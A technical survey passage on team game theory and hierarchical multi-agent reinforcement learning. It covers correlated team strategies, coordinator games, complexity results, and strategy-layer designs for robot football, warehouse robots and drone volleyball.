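The same game also has a local equilibrium worth nothing to the team. If both teammates go left and the opponent goes right, neither teammate can match both the opponent and its partner at once, so neither can gain by switching alone. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that the team-maxmin equilibrium can be infinitely better than the worst local equilibrium, even in games this small. A team in this position would gain a lot just by agreeing on its probabilities, even without a shared signal.

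Basilico and colleagues also work out the most that a shared signal can add. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $m$ actions per player, correlation multiplies the team's guarantee by at most $m^{N-1}$. Their proof turns a correlated strategy into separate ones:

1. Take a correlated strategy $\mu$ that guarantees $v$.
2. Let one teammate play each of its actions as often as it does under $\mu$.
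3. Let every other teammate choose with equal probability among the actions that it uses under $\mu$.
4. Each joint action $a$ then comes up with probability at least $\mu(a)/m^{N-1}$. Since no payoff is negative, the team still gets at least $v/m^{N-1}$.

The left-right game, with two teammates and two actions, reaches this limit with a factor of 2. For three teammates with ten actions each, the limit is 100. In team rock-paper-scissors, correlation raises the guarantee on the 0-to-1 scale from about 0.42 to 0.5, a factor of only 1.18. In the ten-player game where everyone should switch from 1 to 0, the team still has to find the best plan, but correlation adds nothing because that plan involves no randomness.

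### One imagined player who forgets

In most games the players act many times and learn different things along the way. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes teams in such games using a coordinator game, in which one imagined player, the coordinator, makes all of the team's choices and a second coordinator makes all of the opponents' choices.

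The coordinator knows only what the player whose turn it is knows. If it remembered everything its players had seen, it would be too powerful, because real teammates may have no way to share what they know. When play passes from drone 1 to drone 2, for example, the coordinator forgets anything that only drone 1 saw, as well as what drone 1 did if drone 2 could not see it. Game theorists call this imperfect recall.

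By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall does as well by randomising at each decision as by picking a complete plan at random before the game. A forgetful coordinator can do worse by randomising at each decision. If it tosses a coin on drone 1's turn, it no longer knows the result on drone 2's turn, so it is in the same position as teammates tossing separate coins. Picking a complete plan before the game instead lets it choose both drones' actions with the same draw. When the coordinators may pick complete plans at random, the Nash equilibrium of the coordinator game is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation. Since each coordinator controls a whole team, this is also a global equilibrium.

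The paper illustrates this with a game about secret messages. One player sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and announces a bit that everyone hears. Its teammate and an opponent then each guess the original bit. The team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the team's players randomize using separate coins, they can average at most −1/2, because the opponent learns everything the teammate learns from the announcement.

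With a shared coin, the teammates can agree that one will announce the true bit on heads and the opposite on tails. The other knows how the coin landed, so they always guess correctly. The opponent learns nothing from the announcement and is right half the time, so the team averages 0. The coin works as the key to a code, letting the team communicate over a channel the opponent can hear.

A plan lists one action for every situation that each player might recognise. The team picks a plan at random before the match, each player memorises its own part, and nobody needs to communicate again. The pools of saved policies in PSRO and fictitious cross-play work the same way if the whole team uses the same entry. In Xu and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, the mixture over fictitious cross-play's pool reached the global equilibrium quickly, while the mixture over PSRO's pool circled the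 equilibrium and approached it slowly.

A plan must also be hard to recognise during the match. If the teams play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a team that draws "Rock" once and plays it throughout will soon become predictable. It needs to draw a sequence of 20 moves instead, and there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. A strategy layer can avoid drawing from such a long list by sampling a new team choice at each decision time and sending each player its part as an order.

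### Talking before and during the match

A strategy layer can also pass on information during play, which a plan agreed beforehand cannot do. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares three cases for a team against one opponent, in which the teammates may communicate throughout the match, only before it, or not at all. In the first case, a mediator collects what the teammates observe and recommends actions to them.

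We can see the difference by adding a scout to the left-right game, with $K = 1$. The scout sees which way the opponent has gone but makes no choice itself.

| Communication | How the team plays | Team's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the match | The scout reports the opponent's choice and both teammates follow it | 1 |
| Before the match only | The teammates use a shared coin | 1/2 |
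| None | Each teammate tosses its own coin | 1/4 |

More communication never lowers the team's best guarantee, and the possible gains grow with the size of the game. In examples with $L$ possible endings, Celli and Gatti show that talking during play can be worth $\sqrt{L}$ times as much as a prior agreement, and that a prior agreement can be worth $L/4$ times as much as no communication.

Communication mattered far less in randomly generated games. In the theoretical examples with two teammates, one opponent and 2,048 endings, talking during play can multiply the team's payoff by about 45 compared with a prior agreement. In the random games, the average factor was less than 2, and the gains grew with the amount of hidden information. However, each ending's payoff was drawn independently between 0 and 1, so few of these games would depend on teammates matching each other exactly, whereas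 drone volleyball often does.

A strategy layer that sees everything and sends secret orders at every step can do as well as the mediator. The RoboCup coach, with its two messages a minute, falls between the mediator and a prior agreement.

### How hard the best plan is to find

If everyone acts once and at the same time, a shared signal makes the problem easier to solve. The team chooses a probability for each joint action, and its payoff is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Linear programming can find the best choice quickly relative to the size of the payoff table, though the table itself grows exponentially with the number of teammates. If teammates randomize independently, the payoff contains products of their probabilities, and finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

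In games with several steps, a shared signal no longer makes the team's best strategy easy to compute. Celli and Gatti show that finding the best correlated strategy is NP-hard even with only two teammates, if each may face many different situations. If the teammates can talk throughout the match, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the team then acts like one player with perfect recall.

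An opposing team makes matters harder still. Carminati and colleagues settle the complexity of each case:

| | One opponent | Opposing team |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | NP-complete | $\Delta_2^P$-complete |
| Separate coins | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

A program that can call a solver for NP problems can solve any problem in $\Delta_2^P$ in polynomial time. A problem in $\Sigma_2^P$ is to decide whether one side has a choice that works against every possible reply, and researchers generally believe that the hardest of these problems are harder than any in $\Delta_2^P$. The results for two teams hold even when each team has a constant number of players and the game involves no chance.

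Local equilibria are easier to find. For games against a single opponent, Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm that gradually improves the team's worst-case payoff until small changes no longer help, then uses a linear program to find the opponent's side of the equilibrium. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the most any player could still gain by changing strategy alone. The result may be one of the poor local equilibria described above. Anagnostides and colleagues left the case of two full teams open.

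### Instructions for every hand

One practical approach is to build up a collection of team plans a few at a time. Celli and Gatti prove that the team never needs to mix more plans than the opponent has sequences of actions, so most possible plans are unnecessary. Their column-generation algorithm adds plans in rounds, much as PSRO adds policies, but finds each team best response by exact optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. It stops when the best response is already in the collection. The main difficulty is finding the best response, which is itself NP-hard.

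Another approach gives the coordinator a perfect memory by limiting what it learns. *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) uses a coordinator that knows only what every team member knows. Suppose a poker player holds a jack, queen or king and can bet or fold. The coordinator does not see the card, so it gives an instruction for each possibility, such as "bet with a king, otherwise fold". If the player bets, both its teammate and the coordinator can infer the king. Since the coordinator never learns anything it must later forget, standard methods for two-player games apply.

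The drawback is that the number of possible instructions grows exponentially with the number of hands a player could hold. With two actions, three possible cards allow $2^3 = 8$ instructions, and 13 allow 8,192. A player in Texas hold'em poker can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, so the number of possible instructions has 400 digits.

*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) makes the game tree smaller by branching on the cards that teammates might hold instead of on complete sets of instructions. With 13 cards, two actions and two teammates, the tree grows by a factor of 576 by the paper's formula when each teammate takes one turn, compared with about 67 million for the 2022 method. In small poker games, the new method ran 183 to 694 times faster.

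The paper also states that the converted game has the same equilibria as the original, which is hard to reconcile with the complexity results. For a fixed number of teammates and turns, the size given by the formula grows only polynomially with the number of cards. An exact conversion of that size into an ordinary two-player game with perfect recall would make an NP-hard problem solvable in polynomial time. The speed-ups in poker are therefore weak evidence that the method would be exact for every team game.

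The 2026 paper by Carminati and colleagues keeps the instructions but stores the game more compactly. At each point, the coordinator has a belief, a set of positions that it can't tell apart using information it will never forget. In the poker example, the belief after the bet contains only positions in which the player holds a king. Different histories can lead to the same belief, and the best way to continue doesn't depend on which history led there. The method therefore stores each belief once, in a graph, instead of repeating it across the branches of a tree.

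The saving is large because the length of the game drops out of the exponent. Let $b$ be the largest number of actions at any decision, $d$ the length of the game and $|H|$ the number of positions in the original game. The information complexity $k$ roughly counts the private situations that teammates might be in, given what the whole team knows. A tree of beliefs can have up to $b^{(2k+1)d}$ positions, while the graph for each team has at most

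$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

connections. In a three-player poker game with eight cards, the original tree has 8,401 positions. The belief tree has 618 million, and the larger of the two graphs has 1.8 million points.

The researchers timed this method against an improved version of column generation. The table shows the total time to solve games of two players against one to an accuracy of 0.001:

| Game | Positions | $k$ | Belief graph | Column generation |
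|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, five bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 29 seconds | More than 6 hours |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 1.4 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Kuhn poker, eight cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1.2 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, twelve cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 0.9 seconds |

The belief graph is much faster than column generation when teammates know nearly the same things, even in a large game, but much slower when each player has many possible secrets. A strategy layer that shares its view with all the players lowers $k$ and makes good joint play easier to compute. However, these methods need an explicit list of positions, which isn't feasible for simulated football or a drone rally.

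### Learning what a signal means

For games too large to write down, a team can learn to use a shared signal from experience. Cacciamani and colleagues call their method signal-mediated strategies. It trains the team in two phases:

1. The teammates play against the opponent in training while sharing all their private information, as though they were one player. The method stores the resulting games.
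2. From the stored games, the method learns how often to draw each signal and trains a neural network for each player. Each network takes the player's own observations and the signal as inputs.

At the start of a match, the team draws one signal, which every player receives. The signal has no preset meaning. In the left-right game, the players could learn that one signal means "both go left" and another means "both go right", and that each should come up half the time. Without a shared signal, their networks could only randomise separately, however long they trained. The method learned coordinated play in several small games where earlier multi-agent learning methods had failed, and in a simple patrolling game on a grid.

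Its weakness is the information sharing in the first phase. A poker player that sees its teammate's king during training may fold for that reason, but it won't see the king in a real match. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that their approach reaches the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation only when teammates have symmetric observations, meaning they all see the same moves by the opponent and by chance. Drones that see the ball from different angles don't meet this condition exactly, but they come closer if they all receive the strategy layer's view as well.

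### When teammates want different things

All these results rely on teammates having the same payoff. But a team may include players with different owners, or players that learned from individual rewards, as Kim and colleagues' robot goalkeeper and forwards did. Such a player might do better for itself by ignoring the plan.

Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, gives an example based on the game of chicken. Two teammates each choose to dare or to yield, while an opponent plays a fixed action that is always its best:

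| | Teammate 2 dares | Teammate 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Teammate 1 yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If the team's designers look only at the total payoff, both players should yield, which gives 12. But each player could then earn 7 instead of 6 by daring while the other yields. If one dares, the total falls to 9, and if both do, it falls to 0.

A co-opetition equilibrium adds a condition to rule out such plans. The opponent must be playing a best response to the team, as before. In addition, each teammate hears a private recommendation, and no teammate may be able to gain by disobeying it. For every teammate $i$, recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

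$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i}) \big[ u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, y) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}, y) \big] \ge 0.$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other teammates' actions, $u_i$ is teammate $i$'s own payoff and $y$ is the opponent's strategy.

In the example, the best such plan tells both teammates to yield half the time. A quarter of the time it tells the first to dare and the second to yield, and a quarter of the time the reverse. A teammate told to yield knows that its partner will yield with probability 2/3. It expects $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 14/3$ from obeying and $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 7 = 14/3$ from daring, so it gains nothing by disobeying. A teammate told to dare knows that its partner will yield, so it earns 7 by obeying instead of 6. The team averages 10.5 in total, compared with about 9.3 at the best equilibrium without a shared signal.

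Secrecy now matters within the team as well. If both teammates could see the whole draw, each would dare whenever the plan called for both to yield. Teammates with identical payoffs can all see the whole draw without this risk.

Zhang proves that every finite game of this kind has a co-opetition equilibrium, because any Nash equilibrium meets the conditions. Finding the equilibrium with the highest team total is NP-hard in general, but linear programming can find it in polynomial time for a class of zero-sum games that includes those with identical payoffs.

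## What the strategy layer sees, decides and sends to each player

In the theory of team games, a coordinator can recommend any joint action, and its recommendations arrive immediately. The theory leaves designers of a working strategy layer to decide what the layer observes, when it acts, what an order contains, and how the layer chooses orders for several players together.

Robot football teams answered these questions long before anyone trained a strategy layer with deep neural networks. Stone (1998) describes the locker-room agreement, a set of conventions that all players memorise before a match. It defines roles and rules for swapping them, formations of several roles, and set plays, which are multi-step plans for particular situations. For example, the players may agree to switch to an attacking formation if they are losing and little time remains. They can all read the score and the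 clock, so they switch together without sending a message.

A simulated team with such an agreement reached the semi-finals of the 29-team RoboCup-97 contest and outscored its opponents 67–9 over six games (Stone and Veloso, 1999, *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*). Stone reports that a team of real robots with the same teamwork structure won the small-size league. The opponents were other researchers' programs, whereas most later systems faced only scripted opponents, but the scores also reflect how well the players moved and kicked. An agreement covers only the situations its designers foresaw, and it can fail if the players see different things.

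### What the layer observes

Some strategy layers see the whole game directly, as the RoboCup coach does, while others combine what the players see. In *HAMMER* (Gupta and Mohalik, 2021), a central agent receives every player's current observation and last action. At each step, it sends each player a short list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. The central agent in *Revisiting the Master-Slave Architecture in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) receives both a map of the whole area and messages from the players.

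Giving players more information can make them play worse. In HAMMER's navigation task, three players have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Players who received everyone's observations did much worse than players who saw only their own. Performance did not drop this way when the central agent instead sent messages of four numbers, distilled from the 18 it saw. But the gain over no messages was small, with an average score of −61.5 compared with −63.9 and standard errors of 12.6 and 4.7. Gupta and Mohalik acknowledge that some of their differences are unlikely to be statistically significant.

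Tang and colleagues measured what sharing information adds in a basketball game where three defenders face an attacking team run by a built-in program. Each defender repeatedly chooses a goal, such as running to a certain attacker, and a trained skill carries it out. In hierarchical communication (h-Comm), each defender also receives the average of its teammates' internal network activations before choosing. Hierarchical QMIX (h-Qmix) instead trains the defenders centrally and has them act separately.

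| Defending team | Shots blocked | Shots missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent players without separate skills | 2% | 25% |
| Trained skills, random goals | 16% | 43% |
| Trained skills, goals learned separately | 27% | 50% |
| h-Comm | 34% | 55% |
| h-Qmix | 30% | 55% |

Most of the improvement came from having good skills, since even choosing goals at random raised the share of missed shots from 25% to 43%. Learning to choose goals added seven percentage points, and coordinating the choices added another five. Central training alone (h-Qmix) forced as many misses as communication during play (h-Comm), although h-Comm blocked more shots. The h-Qmix players mostly marked one attacker each, while the h-Comm players often converged on the same attacker and sometimes left another free.

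### When new orders go out

The strategy layer can act at fixed intervals, after certain events in the game, or whenever a player finishes its task. Short intervals let the team react quickly, but they give the layer more decisions to learn. *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (Yang, Borovikov and Zha, 2020) compared orders lasting 5, 10 and 20 steps in a simple three-a-side team sport. Teams did better when orders lasted 10 or 20 steps than when they lasted 5.

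The basketball defenders keep a goal for up to 15 steps, but all of them choose again if the attackers pass the ball. Tang and colleagues also let each defender choose a new goal as soon as it reached or left a good defensive position. When defenders chose separately in this way, h-Comm's share of blocked shots fell from 34% to 30%, and its share of missed shots fell from 55% to 53%.

*HiMacMic* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found instead that players did worse when they all had to choose at the same time. In this system, each player's upper policy normally picks a position and a deadline, and chooses again when the deadline passes. Making the players choose together lowered the results in all nine scenarios tested, and in a difficult football counterattack the success rate fell from 79.8% to 69.1%.

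The tasks may explain the difference. A pass in basketball changes every defender's job at once, so a common clock fits well. In HiMacMic's cooking task, one player may still be chopping vegetables when the other is ready to fetch a plate, and a common clock would make one of them wait. Volleyball is more like basketball, because each touch of the ball changes what all three drones should do.

### Valuing an order that lasts several steps

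To learn which orders work, the layer needs to estimate the value $Q(s,z)$ of giving order $z$ in state $s$. If the order lasts $\tau$ steps, the learning target is

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^\tau \max_{z'} Q(s_{t+\tau}, z').$$

To the payoff credited to the order itself, this target adds the value of the best next order, discounted for the time that has passed. Suppose an order lasts three steps, earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and leads to a state where the best next order is worth 2. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is

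$$y = 0.95^2 \times 1 + 0.95^3 \times 2 \approx 2.62.$$

If the layer discounted the next state by only one step, it would get 2.80 instead. This error grows with the length of the order, so slow orders would look better than they are.

Long orders also give the layer little experience to learn from, since a 500-step match with ten-step orders contains only 50 decisions. Tang and colleagues therefore treat each step within an order as another starting point. In the example, the second and third steps give additional targets of about 2.76 and 2.90. Their method also replays together the experiences that players had at the same moment, so that each player learns from what its teammates were doing. With both changes, defenders who learned their goals separately blocked 36% of shots instead of 27%, about as many as those using h-Comm. The changes helped defenders using h-Comm much less, raising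 their blocks from 34% to 37%.

Letting players change orders at different times causes a further problem, because central training requires comparing their orders over the same period. Suppose player 1 keeps an order for nine steps, while player 2 changes its order after five. Tang and colleagues suggest splitting player 1's experience after step five as well, which gives two matching periods of five and four steps.

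### What an order contains

Named skills and goals, like those of the basketball defenders, are the easiest orders for people to understand and check, but someone has to define each one and usually write a reward for it.

An order can instead give a target position. HiMacMic divides the playing area into a grid and counts which cells the players visited in successful games. The upper policy learns to favour these cells, and the lower policy earns a reward for getting close to the chosen one. The success rate depended heavily on the size of the cells. With orders of at most four steps, it averaged 68% across two football scenarios with 9 cells, 83% with 25 and 60% with 49. In one of the scenarios, one player dribbled into the penalty area alone when the grid had 9 cells, while all the players went to the same small area in front of the goalkeeper when it had 49.

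Learned codes avoid the need to define skills in advance. Yang and colleagues give each player one of four or eight codes that mean nothing at first. A separate network, the decoder, tries to work out from a player's movements which code it has. The player's reward combines the team's reward with the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct code:

$$R_L = \alpha R_{\text{team}} + (1-\alpha)\,p(z \mid \text{movements}).$$

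The second term makes the codes produce different behaviour, and the first makes this behaviour useful. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls gradually to as low as 0.6 as the team improves. In one team with four codes, one code led players to defend the goal and steal the ball, while another produced the most goals. Players with skills trained on hand-written rewards still won more often than those using the learned codes. Behaviour that a decoder can recognise may also be easy for an opponent to recognise, but the scripted opponents in these tests could not exploit this.

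With their usual teammates, these players did worse than a QMIX team without skills. They won 46% of games and lost 39%, while the QMIX team won 55% and lost 23%. With two scripted teammates, they did better than the QMIX player, winning 52% and losing 45% while it won 45% and lost 51%. Each player had learned its skills separately, which may have made it less dependent on familiar partners.

Codes can also be continuous. *Hierarchical Strategies for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ibrahim and Fayad, 2022) trains a central policy that reads all the players' histories and produces two kinds of code, one for each player's own behaviour and one for its relations with teammates. The codes stay fixed for a set number of steps, and a second network learns to predict what the players will do under them. The team won more than 95% of full football games in the simulator.

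Orders can influence a player's choice without deciding it. At every step, Kong and colleagues' central agent sends each player a proposed action, and the network adds it to the player's own proposal. HAMMER's players may ignore its messages altogether.

In *Coordination Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Lau, Lee and Hsu, 2012), the upper level rules out bad combinations of actions. In the paper's football example, the player with the ball has five possible actions and its two teammates have four and two, which makes 40 joint actions. Two rules against risky passes remove 14 of them. The upper level learns when to apply such rules, because a pass to a closely marked teammate may be worth the risk if that teammate is right in front of the goal.

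The number of possible orders limits how much the layer can tell a player. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) proves this for robots in groups, where each group's coordinator turns reports from the other groups into a single code. If there are $|\mathcal{R}|$ possible codes, at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ bits of outside information can influence the moves that the group's policy proposes. With seven codes, the limit is about 2.8 bits. A larger set of orders can convey more, but the layer then has more to learn.

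### Choosing orders for several players together

Suppose the layer can give each of three players one of seven skills. A network with one output for every joint order needs $7^3 = 343$ outputs. A network with a separate output head for each player, meaning a final part with one output per skill, needs only $3 \times 7 = 21$. With eleven players, the first network needs about 2 billion outputs and the second needs 77.

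The drawback is that separate heads choose independently:

$$\pi(z_1,z_2,z_3 \mid s) = \pi_1(z_1 \mid s)\,\pi_2(z_2 \mid s)\,\pi_3(z_3 \mid s).$$

A team with a fixed plan can live with this, because all the heads receive the same state and can learn orders that fit together. But the heads cannot randomise jointly, just as teammates with separate coins cannot. Suppose exactly one of three drones should attack, and the opponents should not be able to guess which. If each head orders an attack with probability 1/3, exactly one drone attacks only

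$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 44\%$$

of the time. Otherwise, the team has no attacker or more than one. Like separate learners, the heads can also get stuck in a local equilibrium during training.

One solution is to choose the orders in sequence, with each choice depending on the ones before it:

$$\pi(z_1,z_2,z_3 \mid s) = \pi_1(z_1 \mid s)\,\pi_2(z_2 \mid s,z_1)\,\pi_3(z_3 \mid s,z_1,z_2).$$

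The layer orders drone 1 to attack with probability 1/3. If drone 1 is not chosen, the layer orders drone 2 to attack with probability 1/2, and if neither is chosen, it orders drone 3 to attack. Exactly one drone always attacks, and each is equally likely to be chosen. This method can represent any joint distribution with only seven outputs per choice, but the layer has to make the choices one after another.

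Another solution is a common random code, which acts as a shared signal inside the network. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HCPO*, use a central conductor that draws one of $K$ instructions at each step and sends the same one to all players. For a given instruction $M$, the players choose their actions separately, but the overall result is a mixture:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{M=1}^{K} w(M \mid s) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s,M).$$

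Three instructions are enough for the drone example, because each can name a different attacker. They are also enough for team rock-paper-scissors, with one instruction for each move.

HCPO won at least 90% of its battles on all five StarCraft II maps tested, and it learned faster with the conductor than without it. A conductor that chose instructions at random did worse than a trained one, so the benefit did not come from random variation alone. However, the opponents were built-in programs that do not adapt, and a fixed plan can be enough to beat them, so these battles provide little evidence about the value of joint randomisation.

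A layer that estimates values can also avoid comparing all 343 joint orders. In h-Qmix, each player has its own value for each order, and a mixing network combines them into a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ that never falls when one of them rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

The best joint order then combines each player's own best order. But a player's ranking of its orders cannot depend on what its teammates receive, so the mixing network cannot exactly represent the drone example, where attacking is good for a drone only if no other drone attacks.

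Lau and colleagues instead use a coordination graph, which adds up values for pairs of players. With seven orders, this takes $3 \times 49 = 147$ values for three players and 2,695 for eleven, compared with 2 billion for a full table for eleven players. The values can encode that two players should not both attack. When many pairs interact, finding the exact best combination becomes slow, and the faster approximate method sometimes picks actions that the upper level has ruled out.

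### When an order is late or missing

If the layer sends orders every ten steps and the network loses 60% of them at random, a player receives a new one only every 25 steps on average. The simplest response is for the player to keep following its last order. That may be fine for "guard the left side", but not for "take the serve" once a teammate has taken it. An order that reaches only part of the team can be worse than one that reaches nobody. If the layer moves the attack from drone 1 to drone 3 and drone 1 misses the message, both will attack.

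Robot football teams dealt with slow communication by storing the playbook in every robot. McMillen and Veloso (2006) did this for AIBO robot dogs and assigned roles in a way that tolerates faults and minimizes role changes. A team can also rank its positions by importance, so that when some robots break down, the rest fill the most important positions first.

Learned systems can give each player its own copy of the strategy layer. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2020) introduced CoachReg, which uses a coach only during training. The coach sees all the observations and chooses one of several modes for the whole team. Each mode activates a different part of the players' networks. Every player learns to predict the coach's mode from its own observation, and the coach learns to choose modes that the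 players can predict. After training, the players usually switch modes together without any messages.

In a football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, CoachReg players had an average return of 0.088, compared with 0.004 for the same learning method without a coach. Both returns are low, but only the CoachReg players reliably achieved a positive return across training runs. In another task, two connected players had to reach separate landmarks. They scored 31.1 with CoachReg, 18.1 with the basic method, and 18.4 with modes but no coach to synchronise them, so synchronisation mattered more than the modes themselves.

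HCPO also trains a local copy of the conductor for each player. It first trains the central conductor, then adjusts each copy to give the instructions probabilities similar to the central conductor's, using only that player's observation. This process is called distillation. In one comparison, teams with local copies had about the same median return as teams with the central conductor.

Distillation does not preserve the common random draw. If two instructions are equally likely and three players each draw their own, all three agree only a quarter of the time. They could always follow the most likely instruction, but this would make them more predictable. They could also start their random number generators from the same secret seed, giving them a shared signal without messages. Roy and colleagues note that MAVEN, a 2019 method that draws one code at the start of a game, needs matching seeds.

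The designs therefore differ in how much they depend on messages during a match. All of them except HCPO and the warehouse system date from before 2025, so their results are not a guide to current performance.

| Design | What guides each player | When it changes | Messages needed during play | Opponents in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and Veloso | Role, formation or set play | On agreed conditions | Few or none | Other teams' programs |
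| Kong and colleagues | Proposed action | Every step | Yes | Scripted or none |
| Tang and colleagues, h-Comm | Named goal | Within 15 steps or at a pass | Yes, between players | Scripted |
| Tang and colleagues, h-Qmix | Named goal | Within 15 steps or at a pass | No | Scripted |
| Yang and colleagues | Learned code | Every 10 steps | No | Scripted |
| Roy and colleagues, CoachReg | Team mode | Every step | No | Scripted or none |
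| Gupta and Mohalik, HAMMER | Learned message | Every step | Yes | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, HiMacMic | Position and deadline | At each player's deadline | No | Scripted or none |
| Liu and colleagues, HCPO | Common instruction | Every step | No, with local copies | Scripted or none |
| Sun and colleagues | Code for each group | Every step | Yes, but some may be lost | None |

Sun and colleagues keep the messages and fill in the missing ones. Their simulated warehouse has up to 100 robots in four groups, each with a coordinator that always knows where its own robots are. When a message between groups is lost, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, estimates the missing positions and actions from earlier messages. During training, it learns by comparing its estimates with the true messages. With 100 robots, the communication load is at most 3/99, or about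 3%, of what it would be if every robot communicated directly with every other.

Before the robots move, a safety filter checks whether their next positions could cause a collision. If so, the filter searches for a safe alternative that changes as few moves as possible, and if it finds none, the whole group waits. In tests with 20% of messages lost, no robots collided, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of moves. The guarantee against collisions between groups holds only if the coordinator has the other robots' correct positions, so it weakens when the positions are estimates.

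When 20%, 40% or 60% of messages were lost, teams of 40 and 60 robots completed more of their tasks than teams using IC3Net, an earlier method for learning to communicate. The comparison does not separate the benefit of predicting messages from that of the groups or the safety filter. It also tests only the loss of information about other groups, because each coordinator's commands always reach its own robots. Waiting is a reasonable default for warehouse robots, but a drone that waits during a rally will probably let the ball drop.

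## Training the strategy and the players' skills

A strategy layer's performance is limited by the skills that carry out its orders. Suppose a drone team plans to return every ball in three touches (a pass, a set and an attack). The full sequence succeeds 73% of the time if each touch succeeds 90% of the time, but only 12.5% of the time if each touch succeeds half the time. A strategy layer trained with the weaker skills will learn to avoid this plan, even if it would be the best one for drones that play well.

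The skills depend on the strategy too. A high, slow set is ideal if a teammate is waiting to attack the ball, but useless if the team wants to surprise its opponents by sending the second touch straight over the net. Anyone who trains the set skill first has to guess what the strategy will need. Suppose the team's chances of winning a rally are as follows:

| | Setter lifts the ball | Setter hits it over the net |
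|---|---|---|
| Strategy plans three touches | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Strategy plans two touches | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A team that starts with three touches and a high set does worse if it changes only the skill or only the strategy, but better if it changes both. It is stuck in a local equilibrium between its own strategy and its players' skills.

Learning everything at once from match results avoids the guess, but it is very hard. Xu and colleagues tried four self-play methods in their volleyball simulator without separate skills. In three-a-side games the drones learned to serve but developed no advanced team strategy, and in six-a-side games they could not serve over the net. They then trained five skills separately and wrote a simple strategy by hand that sent attacks left or right at random. The resulting team won 69.5% of 1,000 three-a-side rallies against plain self-play, which none of the other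 three methods could beat head to head.

Hierarchical Co-Self-Play, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for the three-a-side game, learns both levels without human demonstrations. Training has three stages:

1. The researchers train each skill by itself, with a reward written for that skill.
2. They freeze the skills and train the strategy layer by self-play between teams.
3. They let the strategy and one skill at a time change together, then train a new strategy that can use both the old and the improved skills.

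### Practising seven skills

| Skill | What the drone does | Details in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | Hits the ball into the opponents' court | Target point |
| Receive | Passes the opponents' serve to the setter | None |
| Pass | Passes the opponents' attack to the setter | Left or right |
| Set | Lifts the ball for the attacker | None |
| Attack | Hits the ball into the opponents' court | Left or right |
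| Hover | Steadies itself after a hit | Which skill it has just used |
| GoTo | Flies to a position | Target position |

Each skill's input covers its own drone, the ball and the details in the order, but not the other drones, so training a skill is close to a single-agent problem. Zhang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change a policy. Since the skills have no information about teammates, the orders have to keep the drones out of each other's way.

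The reward for a ball skill covers the approach, the hit and the result. A receiving drone, for example, earns 150 points for hitting the ball, up to 150 for sending it towards the setter and up to 200 if the ball rises above three metres. The drone loses 100 points if it crashes into the ground.

Such detailed rewards take effort to write, but simple ones can fail. In a drill where one drone sets and another attacks, Xu and colleagues found that a multi-agent version of PPO succeeded 99% of the time with extra rewards for useful behaviour and 25% without them. When a board defended the other side, it succeeded 75% of the time with the extra rewards and 25% without them.

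A skill also has to start from wherever the previous one leaves the drone and the ball. Zhang and colleagues use a method called policy chaining, in which the attacker trains with a teammate that has already learned to set, so the attacker practises on sets like those it will get in a match. The passing drone trains against opponents that set and attack. Each kind of hit leaves the drone in a different state, so the hover skill has five policies, one for each kind of hit.

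To test policy chaining, the researchers trained a single policy with both rewards to attack and then hover. It attacked about as well as the chained skills but never learned to hover afterwards. Policy chaining also led to an attack that nobody had designed, in which a front flip makes the drone hit the ball harder.

### Training the strategy on frozen skills

The strategy layer is a small neural network that receives 100 numbers describing all six drones, the ball and the state of the rally. It has a separate output head for each of its team's three drones, with six options for the passer, three for the setter and four for the attacker. This design leaves only 72 joint orders, but it also builds the usual division of roles into the network.

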